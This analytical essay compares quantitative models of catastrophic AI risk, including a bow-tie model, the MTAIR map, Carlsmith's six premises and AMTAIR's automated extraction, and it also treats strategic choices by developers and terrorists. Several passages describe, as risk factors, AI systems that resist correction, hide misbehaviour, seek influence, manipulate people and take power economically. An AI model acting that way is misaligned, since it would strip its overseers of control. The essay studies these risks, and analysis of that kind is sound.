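The average is 17.6 percent, up from 12.4 percent. The increase has the same cause as in the earlier example of three safeguards sharing a condition. Using the OR formula within each case instead of adding the paths gives 15.6 percent, so the choice of rule matters more when the probabilities are large.

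The two cases are more informative than the average. The risk is about 32 percent with a race and 3 percent without one, both far outside the published interval. This version also does not change the base probabilities, although racing might well make the threats themselves more common.

### What the sensitivity test measures

The researchers tested five groups of inputs. They moved each group to its low bounds and then to its high bounds, keeping everything else at its base value:

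| Group | Paths affected | Change in the total, relative to 12.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Base probabilities of the threats | Six | 36 to 40% |
| Scalable alignment | Three | About 10.5% |
| International governance | Two | 5 to 6% |
| Shutdown and kill switches | One | 5 to 6% |
| Access control and licensing | One | About 4% |

Varying the base probabilities moves the total between 8.2 and 17.9 percent. They rank first partly because the group includes an input on every path. The researchers split the barriers into small groups and never varied them all together. Varying all the barriers at once moves the total between 6.6 and 20.8 percent, a wider range than the base probabilities produce.

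Governance scores low for a similar reason. Its two paths contribute about 36 percent of the total, and its range lets the failure probability vary by 18 percent in either direction, so the total changes by only roughly 6 percent. The low score therefore depends largely on where the researchers placed governance in the model and how wide they made its range.

The model could reasonably include international governance in more places. Compute and model scaling controls appear on three paths, and the notes assume these controls are enforced globally, which would presumably require some form of international governance. The sensitivity test leaves these controls out. Varying them alone changes the total by about 11.5 percent, slightly more than varying scalable alignment does, and varying them together with governance changes it by 17 to 19 percent.

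Governance could also reduce the risk by making a race less likely. In the version of the model that includes racing, an agreement that cut the probability of a race from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the total probability of loss of control from 17.6 to 8.9 percent. The original diagram omits racing, so its low score for governance leaves out this benefit and is a poor guide to ranking interventions.

### A severity score that is not conditional

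On the right of the bow-tie are six consequences, each with a severity from 1 to 10 and two or three mitigating barriers. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the chance that a consequence follows once people have lost control:

| Consequence | Severity | Mitigating barriers | Chance after loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 8 | Redundant infrastructure (0.45), oversight and monitoring (0.5) | 0.225 |
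| Societal and economic breakdown | 7 | Human overrides (0.55), audits and contingency plans (0.5) | 0.275 |
| Resource shortages | 8 | Monitoring of resource allocation (0.45), rationing and other failsafes (0.5) | 0.225 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 9 | Goal reviews (0.6), corrigibility (0.65) | 0.39 |
| Human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | Global shutdown (0.7), emergency isolation (0.65), international enforcement (0.5) | 0.2275 |
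| Cascading global failures | 10 | Early warning (0.5), stress tests (0.55) | 0.275 |

The study reports an expected severity of 1.85, describes this as conditional on loss of control, and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. But the formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of loss of control. The score is therefore low mainly because it includes the roughly 87 percent chance that people never lose control.

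Removing that factor leaves the sum of each severity times its chance in the last column, about 14 on a 10-point scale. The sum can exceed 10 because several consequences can happen at once and the formula adds their severities. Multiplying the sum by 0.128 gives 1.80, close to the published score.

A better conditional score would count only the worst consequence that occurs. If the six consequences are independent, the expected severity of the worst one is about 7.9, counting cases with no consequence as zero. There is an 85 percent chance that at least one occurs, and the mildest has a severity of 7. So under the study's inputs, mitigation usually fails to prevent serious harm after a loss of control.

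These figures may still be too optimistic, because the model gives the mitigating barriers the same failure probabilities regardless of how people lost control. It gives a global shutdown a 30 percent chance of working even if an AI has already disabled its kill switches. Value lock-in also appears on both sides of the bow-tie, as a threat and as a consequence, which creates the double-counting problem described earlier.

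The 12.8 percent is the probability of losing control, whereas the published estimates the researchers compare it with are for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researchers say their figure agrees with those estimates, which include Carlsmith's updated figure of more than 10 percent and the survey's median of 5 to 10 percent. The bow-tie's closest equivalent to existential catastrophe is its fifth consequence, which has a probability of 0.128 × 0.2275, or about 2.9 percent, well below the published estimates. Even close agreement would be weak evidence for the model, because the researchers used many of the same sources to choose its inputs.

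## Turning a debate into a network: MTAIR, Carlsmith's premises and automated extraction

The bow-tie's inputs came from a debate in which researchers disagree about both how AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely one is. A modeller can also draw the debate itself as a network, with a node for each disputed claim and arrows to the conclusions that depend on it. One project did this by hand for the whole debate, and a later one used language models to extract networks from individual texts. Many later estimates rely on a much simpler model, a chain of six premises. As before, figures introduced with "suppose" are assumptions.

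### The MTAIR map

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputes about AI safety and the links between them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out in 2021 to extend it. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model based on a literature review and discussions with experts. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year.

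The team used Analytica, a program for building decision models in which a single node can contain a smaller diagram, or module. The central event on the map is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do almost all the intellectual work that people do. Five inputs feed the modules on how and when it might arrive:

- progress in neuroscience;
- progress in AI, and how much more HLMI requires;
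- progress in hardware;
- "Race to HLMI";
- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as lessons from human evolution.

Other modules cover how quickly AI improves around that point and whether training produces "mesa-optimisation", in which a system develops its own internal search for ways to reach a goal, perhaps one its developers did not choose. Safety research programmes have their own nodes, with arrows to the problems they might solve.

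For misaligned HLMI to occur, HLMI has to arrive, people have to fail to align it in advance, and they have to be unable to correct it as they go. Correction is easier if the system accepts it. If the system resists, the outcome depends on whether it hides its misbehaviour and on how fast its abilities grow. Racing could therefore contribute to misalignment by speeding up progress and leaving less time to notice problems. People could also correct course if AI systems advanced safety research faster than capabilities.

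Two other conditions connect misalignment to disaster. One is a decisive strategic advantage, which a single project or a coalition could gain. The other is influence-seeking, in which an AI system acquires resources or skills that help it manipulate people, because these are useful for almost any goal.

### How competition changes the type of failure

The map ends in four failure modes, which the team treats as points of no return:

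| Failure mode | Decisive advantage for one project or coalition? | Technical misalignment needed? | Dependence on AI needed? | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | Yes | No, if the people directing the AI have harmful aims | No | The project chooses to pursue the advantage |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | No | Yes | Yes | AI systems pursue targets that differ greatly from what people want |
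| Correlated automation failure | No | Yes | Yes | AI systems seek influence and together take power |
| Extreme Moloch | No | No | No | Competition destroys most of what people value |

The last failure mode takes its name from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about destructive competition. In this outcome, the AI systems can do what their users want, but rival groups use them to get ahead of one another and, in the process, use up most of what those groups care about. A model that begins with misalignment would omit this outcome.

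Government appears in the model mainly as a constraint on decisive advantage, which a project can gain only if "governing systems" fail to stop it. The team counts laws, institutions and social norms as governing systems, along with other AI systems that could resist the leading project.

A project's lead over its rivals also affects whether it can gain the advantage. One module tests for an economic takeover, in which a project outgrows the rest of the world without attacking anyone. This happens if the project's lead is longer than the time it needs to reach half of world output. Suppose the project starts with 0.1 percent of world output and doubles its output every month, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It passes half after ten months, so a one-year lead would be enough for a takeover. With a six-month lead, it would reach only 6 percent before its rivals caught up.

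Under the team's assumptions, a takeover could require at most half of world output, and one achieved through manipulation might require far less. The team points out that Napoleon built his army while he was conquering Europe, not before.

A closer race shortens the lead, which makes a takeover by one project less likely. But the three other failure modes can occur only if nobody has a decisive advantage, so preventing such an advantage makes them possible. Suppose a project gains a decisive advantage with probability 0.4 and causes a catastrophe in half of those cases, while 30 percent of the remaining cases end in one of the other failures. The total probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. If a government halves the chance of a decisive advantage, the risk from a single dominant project falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the total falls only to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

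Competition also appears on the map as an incentive to remove people from decisions, which makes society more dependent on AI. To test a treaty against racing, a modeller would have to trace its effects through "Race to HLMI", this incentive, how far ahead the leading project is, and Extreme Moloch, because changing only "Race to HLMI" could miss much of the effect.

### What the map leaves open

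The MTAIR team warned that the map's arrows show inference and do not necessarily run from cause to effect. They also considered the logic near the failure modes too binary. The map treats the four outcomes as separate, although real disasters could combine them. It omits recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some advanced AI systems are aligned and others are not.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to the team's series of posts, describes the software as a way to support exploration, planning and decisions. In 2021, however, the quantitative part was still largely a plan, and most of the numbers were missing. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, let users replace them with their own, and calculate the results by simulation.

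It is unclear what became of the planned expert estimates. The 2022 summary report describes an initial implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates", which is a capability of the software, not a result. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Meyer, says the team conducted structured expert interviews and tested which inputs mattered most. That account is hard to reconcile with the team's own description of its progress. An analyst can use MTAIR as a checklist of disputes and routes to failure, but should not cite it for a probability of catastrophe.

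### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, by contrast, followed a single route to catastrophe in his 2021 argument and assigned a probability to each step. The argument concerns AI systems with advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategic awareness (they understand how gaining power would affect those plans). He calls these APS systems.

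Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the deadline for all of them is 2070:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
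| Harmful power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He calls the numbers unstable and says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

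In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without publishing new values for the premises. Several changes could produce this increase. For example, raising both 40 percent figures to 57 percent would give 10.4 percent.

A chain of conditional probabilities is easy to update, because the analyst can replace a premise's probability with 1 once it has come true. If APS systems were feasible and the incentives to build them were plainly strong, the other four premises would give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099, or 9.9 percent. The analyst should also reconsider those four probabilities, because the early arrival of APS systems would leave more time for a disaster before 2070 and less time to prepare for it.

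### Where competition is hidden in the chain

None of the six premises is about racing, not even the one about incentives, because Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" in an unusual way. If people want tables, and flammable tables are the most efficient kind to make, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer safe ones. He gives the premise 80 percent, mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks. The remaining 20 percent covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

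Competition affects the next three premises more. A developer that fears its rivals may deploy a system despite doubts about its safety, so a dangerous system can look attractive without deceiving anyone. This raises the probability of alignment difficulty as Carlsmith defines it. For harmful power-seeking, he expects the least responsible developers to take the risk first and others to feel pressure to follow. For disempowerment, he considers whether people would correct the problem after large failures. Safe systems may be slower or more expensive than risky ones, which would disadvantage cautious developers as they tried to respond.

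A shared cause like this made the total wrong in the bow-tie, but it need not do so in Carlsmith's chain, because Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities. If racing makes several premises more likely, the probability of each later premise should already reflect what the earlier ones imply about racing.

The chain is less useful for estimating the effect of a policy on racing. Suppose a race has a probability of 0.5 and affects three of the premises:

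| Premise | With a race | Without a race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The probability that all three premises hold is 0.5 × 0.324 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.17. Multiplying by 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 for the other premises gives a risk of 8.4 percent. An agreement that cut the probability of a race to 0.2 would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent, a fall of 54 percent. A modeller who assumed that racing affected only harmful power-seeking would estimate that the same agreement lowers the probability of that premise from 65 to 50 percent and reduces the risk by only 23 percent. The modeller therefore has to give racing its own node to estimate the benefit of the agreement.

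### Do many premises make the answer too low?

A common objection to such arguments is that dividing an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his estimate.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. The averages in the racing example are the same as Carlsmith's probabilities, so a forecaster who multiplied them would get 5.1 percent. This is too low, because learning that one premise is true makes a race more likely. Once alignment is known to be difficult, the probability of a race rises from 50 to 75 percent and that of harmful power-seeking from 65 to 77.5 percent. If harmful power-seeking also occurs, the probability of disempowerment rises from 40 to 55 percent. The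 updated figures give the correct answer, 8.4 percent. Carlsmith tried to give conditional probabilities, so the example does not prove that his estimate is too low, but it shows how much an incomplete update could matter.

Forecasters may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, each 98 percent likely given the ones before it. Its probability is 0.98⁶, or 89 percent. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 90 percent will calculate 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If someone splits each step in two, the true probability stays the same, but this forecaster's answer falls to 0.9¹², or 28 percent.

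Finally, the conclusion can be true when a premise is false. A system could escape during testing without anyone deploying it, or scientists could build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for AI systems that seek power in ways the premises leave out. His estimate excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people misusing obedient systems.

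He replies that using fewer premises has its own bias, because a single vivid statement can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many steps, and a flaw in one estimation method does not show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises. He gave 65 percent for feasibility, 35 percent for alignment difficulty without assuming strong incentives, and 20 percent for a disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6 percent. Because the shorter argument also covers systems built without strong incentives, its probability should be at least as high as the 5.1 percent from the six-premise version, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The agreement is weak evidence against bias, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and tried to make them consistent. He acknowledges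 that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Having one group judge a short version and another judge a long one would be a better test. A modeller working alone can at least state the probabilities of both survival and failure at each step, and add a branch for routes that bypass a premise.

### The Analytica model of 2023

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) built Carlsmith's premises into a larger model in Analytica. Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander had both worked on MTAIR, so the model continued the earlier plan to add numbers, but it centred on a much narrower argument. The three hoped that explicit models would reduce polarisation, and they recommended representing uncertain quantities with probability distributions.

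A distribution can show disagreement that a single number hides. Suppose the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment are each equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, independently of one another, while Carlsmith's other figures stay fixed. The average risk is still 5.1 percent, but the four equally likely cases have risks of 0.3, 2.2, 2.2 and 15.7 percent. Three of these risks are less than half the average, and the fourth accounts for most of it. A decision-maker might respond by studying what separates the worst case from the rest before choosing a policy.

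A causal chain can also be one of several inputs to a risk estimate. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces an Analytica diagram, which it credits to MTAIR, with Carlsmith's premises as an "inside view" of how events might unfold. The diagram combines their result with "outside views", such as how often earlier technologies transformed society, and gives each a weight. If the inside view gives 5 percent with a weight of 0.7, and an outside view gives 1 percent with a weight of 0.3, the combined estimate is 3.8 percent. A policy that changed only the causal chain would then change the combined estimate by 70 percent of the change in the chain's result, so the modeller should report the chain's result separately when comparing policies.

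A comment on *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a workshop whose participants found the model's threshold of $1 trillion in damage an unnatural step in some scenarios. An AI system might gain resources legally as people delegated more power to it, or take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. In either case, people could permanently lose power before damage reached the threshold. The participants also asked whether money spent on defence should count as damage. A modeller can add these scenarios as a separate route to disempowerment, or replace the damage threshold with a measure of how much control people have lost.

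### Extracting a network with a language model

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that modelling each argument by hand with MTAIR's method took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do much of this work in minutes.

At first, Meyer asked a language model to extract a complete network at once. About half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no clear connection to the text, and repeated runs produced different structures. Meyer therefore separated the structure from the numbers. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the system's design, describes the resulting steps:

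1. A program converts the document to a standard format and selects the passages that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the variables and what influences each one, in an indented text format called ArgDown.
3. The program turns this structure into questions, such as how likely deployment is if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive.
4. A language model answers the questions from stated probabilities where it can, and otherwise from phrases such as "very likely". The result is in an extended format called BayesDown.
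5. The program checks the structure, builds a Bayesian network and draws an interactive diagram.

A person can correct the structure before anyone spends time on the numbers. Where probabilities are missing, the system fills them in with a maximum-entropy rule, which picks the values that add the fewest assumptions. For a yes-or-no variable with no other information, that value is 0.5. Four such values in a chain multiply to about 6 percent, so a default that assumes little about each step can still produce a low overall probability.

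AMTAIR extracted 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report, and its questions required more than 100 probabilities as answers. Carlsmith's main argument gives only six, and the language model inferred the rest, so most of the numbers in the network are the software's interpretation rather than Carlsmith's estimates.

The extracted network does give incentives a place of their own. Whether developers deploy a potentially misaligned system depends on whether the incentives to build it are strong and whether the AI deceives them:

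| Incentives to build | AI deceives its developers | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

In this table, weakening incentives lowers the probability of deployment by 45 percentage points when the AI is not deceptive, compared with 30 when it is. A modeller could connect racing to the incentives node, but to do the same in the six-premise chain they would first have to break up the premises. The software inferred the interaction between incentives and deception, so it is a hypothesis for experts to assess.

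### Errors that a recalculation can catch

The published examples contain numerical errors. BayesDown stores each variable's overall probability as well as its probabilities given its parents. For any variable with parents, the overall probability can be calculated from the rest of the network, so the stored figure is redundant and can contradict the calculated one.

This happens in AMTAIR's simplest test, a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 when it rains and 0.4 when it does not, which gives an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322 that it runs. The network's conditional probabilities make the grass wet with probability 0.453. The published table gives 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, so the two entries appear to be swapped. The program uses the stored figures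 to label and colour the nodes, so a reader of the diagram would see the wrong values.

A similar error affects the main outcome of the network based on Carlsmith. In the printed extract, human disempowerment has a probability of 0.208 and leads to existential catastrophe 95 percent of the time, with no other route to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 0.20, but the extract lists 0.05. The 0.208 is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. The probability of disempowerment should be 0.054, the product for the first five.

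*Context and Theoretical Foundations* also misstates Carlsmith's argument. The paper's main text lists six premises with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 percent and reports a product of about 5 percent, but those numbers multiply to 6.4 percent. Its footnotes give a different list, which leaves out the incentives premise and adds a 70 percent chance that people deploy misaligned systems. An analyst who checked only that the total was close to 5 percent could miss these changes, so the analyst should compare each number with the original text and recalculate every overall probability from the conditional ones.

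### Comparing the software with human readers

Meyer describes the validation as preliminary. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer extracted networks from Carlsmith's report by hand, and *AMTAIR* reports high agreement between their networks and the software's on the main causal chain. It gives no measure of that agreement, such as the share of arrows that matched. The 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy mentioned in the chapter is a level at which the system could be useful, not a test result.

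The thesis covers a second text in more detail, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. According to an appendix to the thesis, *Bucknall Case Study*, they argue that existing kinds of AI could increase existential risk without becoming superintelligent. AI could damage political decision-making, for example through social media, and leave governments less able to prevent nuclear war, pandemics or a climate catastrophe. It could help repressive governments monitor their citizens and stay in power. An AI arms race could also reduce international cooperation and divert resources from other problems.

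Racing can therefore lead to catastrophe in a way that the models of AI failure leave out. Even if every AI system worked as its developers intended, the race could make governments worse at handling a pandemic. Poor political decision-making is also a common cause in the extracted network, with links to nuclear, biological and environmental risks.

Adding probabilities to the extracted structure as it stands could count some catastrophes twice. The structure places "near-term AI" beside nuclear conflict and pandemics as an immediate cause of existential risk, and damaged decision-making leads to all of them. A nuclear war that followed from such damage could therefore count under both "near-term AI" and "nuclear". A modeller could avoid this by keeping near-term AI upstream and adding a separate direct event only for outcomes that the other branches do not cover, such as a permanent repressive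 regime.

The two readers worked independently for four to six hours each and found very similar structures, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. *AMTAIR* suggests that reasonable people could read "may intensify cyber warfare" as anything from 40 to 70 percent. Such differences grow quickly along a chain. Three steps at 40 percent each give a combined probability of 6.4 percent, while three at 70 percent give 34 percent, more than five times as much.

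This exercise tested the human readers more than the software. *AMTAIR* states that the system processed the same paper in under two minutes, but the appendix discusses only how the system "would" handle it and includes no automated network to compare with the manual ones. The readers agreed much more on structure than on probabilities, which supports separating the two, but the exercise does not show how accurately AMTAIR extracts either.

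In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer gives an example of what the software can miss. A text might argue that current methods could achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favour capabilities over safety and make technical solutions insufficient. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives but miss the connection between them, which a model of upstream conditions needs. Meyer also lists deliberate attempts to make the system fail as future work.

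Meyer replies that the realistic alternative is usually no formal model, and that a failed extraction can reveal an ambiguity in the original text. This is a good argument for using the system for first drafts. An analyst could run it several times, keep the arrows that recur, and ask the original writer about the others.

### A policy example

*AMTAIR* uses the Carlsmith network to estimate the effect of mandatory safety certification before deployment. In the network, certification lowers the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

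The arithmetic is roughly right if risk is proportional to the probability of deployment. Starting from 5.1 percent, the new range is 5.1 × 0.1 / 0.7 to 5.1 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.7 to 1.5 percent. However, Meyer bases the new deployment probability on certification being 80 to 90 percent effective. If this means certification blocks 80 to 90 percent of the deployments that would otherwise happen, the remaining probability is 0.07 to 0.14 rather than 0.1 to 0.2, and the risk is 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

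The starting value of 0.7 is a bigger problem. *AMTAIR* attributes it to Carlsmith's original model, but his six premises include no separate probability that people deploy a misaligned system. His 65 percent for harmful power-seeking covers both the deployment of such systems and the damage they then do. A modeller using his premises would have to split that figure in two before changing the probability of deployment alone.

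The estimate also assumes that certification works equally well with or without competitive pressure. Suppose there is a race half the time, and that certification blocks 95 percent of dangerous deployments without a race but only 75 percent with one. Its average effectiveness is then 85 percent, in the middle of Meyer's range. Suppose the risk without certification is 8.4 percent with a race and 1.8 percent without one, an average of 5.1 percent. With certification, the risk is 0.5 × 8.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.05 = 1.1 percent. Applying the average effectiveness to the average risk would give only 0.8 percent, which is too low because certification is less effective when the risk is higher.

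## Representing the choices of developers and states

Many events in a model of AI catastrophe are decisions, such as how long a developer tests a system or whether a government joins a treaty. The models described so far mostly give these decisions fixed probabilities, as an engineer would for a sensor failure. But a developer may take more risks when there is a backup, while a sensor's failure rate stays the same when somebody installs one.

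### What a probability for a choice means

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a developer cutting safety testing. The 0.4 is the modeller's degree of belief about the decision, which the developer may make for definite reasons rather than at random. It depends on circumstances such as current competition, laws and safeguards, and may no longer hold if a policy changes them.

The 0.4 can therefore be a good forecast and still be useless for comparing policies, because the modeller can't work out from it which policy would work. Suppose the developer will cut testing if and only if a rival announces a release date first, which has a probability of 0.4. A pact between the two companies could lower the probability to 0, while a bigger budget for the testing team might not change it.

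A modeller can represent a choice in four ways:

| Representation | When it fits | What the modeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance node with a fixed probability | The policies under study will not affect the choice | A forecast |
| Decision node | The model is meant to advise whoever makes the choice | A list of options and their effects |
| Probability derived from the actor's own decision problem | The actor responds to policy, but its aims or beliefs are uncertain | Estimates of what the actor wants, believes and can do |
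| Game | Several actors respond to one another | The same estimates for every actor, and a rule for predicting their combined choices |

### A safeguard that raises the risk

How a model represents choices can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a developer gains 6 units by racing and loses 100 if a catastrophe occurs. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent if the developer races and 1 percent if it holds back. Its expected payoff is 6 − 8 = −2 from racing and −1 from holding back, so it holds back.

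A new safeguard then halves both risks, to 4 and 0.5 percent. The expected payoffs become 6 − 4 = 2 from racing and −0.5 from holding back, so the developer races and the probability of catastrophe rises from 1 to 4 percent. A modeller who used a chance node, with the probability of racing fixed at 0, would have reported a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent.

In general, write V for the value of racing, L for the developer's loss in a catastrophe, and s for the fraction of the risk that remains with the safeguard. The developer races if:

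V > s × L × (risk with racing − risk without racing)

Here this means 6 > 7s, so the developer races once the safeguard removes more than about 14 percent of the risk. A stronger safeguard can still make everyone safer, but it has to make up for the racing:

| Reduction in both risks | Developer's choice | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Holds back | 1% |
| 10% | Holds back | 0.9% |
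| 50% | Races | 4% |
| 80% | Races | 1.6% |
| 90% | Races | 0.8% |

Most safeguards need not backfire like this. The safeguard that halves both risks backfires only if racing is worth between 3.5 and 7 units to the developer. Below that range the developer holds back with or without the safeguard, and above it the developer races either way, so in both cases the safeguard halves the risk.

The change raises the developer's expected payoff from −1 to 2. People outside the company may get none of the benefits of racing, yet they face four times the risk. A government could prevent this by combining the safeguard with a fine for racing. Any fine above 2.5 units would make the developer hold back, and the risk would then be 0.5 percent.

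### The dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts argued about how to represent people's choices after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents using a method from nuclear reactor safety. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the assessment's 17-stage event tree, which assigned a probability to every decision, including those made by terrorists and by the US government.

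The National Research Council reviewed the assessment at the department's request and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. One objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists look for weaknesses in the defences, so their choices depend on what the defender does.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose experts think that terrorists who attack will use agent A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. The agents would kill 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 people respectively. The government can afford one vaccine, which would save 5,000 lives in an attack with A or 5,000 in an attack with B. The expected deaths from an attack are:

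| Policy | Experts' fixed probabilities | Terrorists choose the deadliest agent |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 5,600 | 10,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 4,600 | 6,000 |
| Vaccine against B | 3,100 | 10,000 |

The vaccine against A saves 4,000 lives instead of 5,000, because the terrorists switch to B. The vaccine against B does nothing against terrorists who were going to use A anyway, although it looks better if the probabilities are fixed.

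The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three alternatives: a decision tree from the terrorists' point of view, a game-theoretic model, and a defender-attacker-defender model. In the last of these, the government invests in defences, the attackers observe them and choose the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. Write d for the defences, a for the attack and m for the response. The government solves:

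minimum over d of [maximum over a of (minimum over m of expected damage)]

Gregory Parnell, who served on the committee, published such a model with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley in 2010. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports their main finding that treating adversaries' decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk. Both effects occur in the vaccine example, where using fixed probabilities ranks B above A (3,000 expected deaths against 2,000) and makes the total too low. Parnell, Smith and Moxley still saw a role for probabilities in assessing what adversaries can do, how vulnerable targets are and how much damage an attack would cause.

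In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other committee members make a weaker argument for the same position. They write that the department's method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because it would have multiplied the deaths by several small probabilities. But a low probability for one particular plot can be reasonable beforehand, even if the total risk from all plots is high. The method's flaw is that it keeps the probabilities fixed when the defences change.

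### The case for using probabilities anyway

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend assigning probabilities to human choices. They argue that every probability expresses a degree of belief given what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and a machine. Analysts can estimate the probability of each attack under the present defences and reassess it when the defences change.

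They also point out that governments already rely on judgments about adversaries, often vaguely worded. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department officials took the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, a disagreement that using a number would at least have exposed.

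The DHS response to the committee included a poll of seven risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic analysis and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, while the other two had reservations about relying on them alone. The poll is weak evidence for the 2006 assessment because the experts answered questions about the methods in general and may not have been familiar with the assessment.

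The two sides agreed on more than their argument suggests. The committee recommended using its alternatives alongside event trees, and Ezell and colleagues accepted that analysts must revise their probabilities after defences change. In the vaccine example, experts who did this properly would move most of the probability to whichever agent had become the deadliest. The two sides still disagreed about whether to derive the new probabilities from a model of the terrorists' decision or ask experts for them directly.

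Deriving actors' choices from a decision model is more practical when comparing many policies, because the model can calculate the response to each one, while ten policies would require ten new sets of expert judgments. Expert judgments may still be preferable because the decision model may be wrong about what the actor wants or notices. Ezell and colleagues observe that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists know about a new defence, and suggest showing the revised risk beside the original one. That uncertainty matters less for a developer's own safeguards, which the developer knows about.

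### Estimates that defeat themselves

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied to Ezell and colleagues that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by probability, and an attacker reads the ranking. The attacker expects the top two to be strongly defended and the bottom two to fail, and so chooses the middle one, which reduces the probability of the top two to zero.

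An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. If attackers choose whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, the ranking would predict their choice just as well if its order were random.

Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce those deaths to 100,000 by defending against only one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for either attack by defending against both. An analyst who assumes that the attacker has the same information as the defender predicts attack B and recommends defending only against B.

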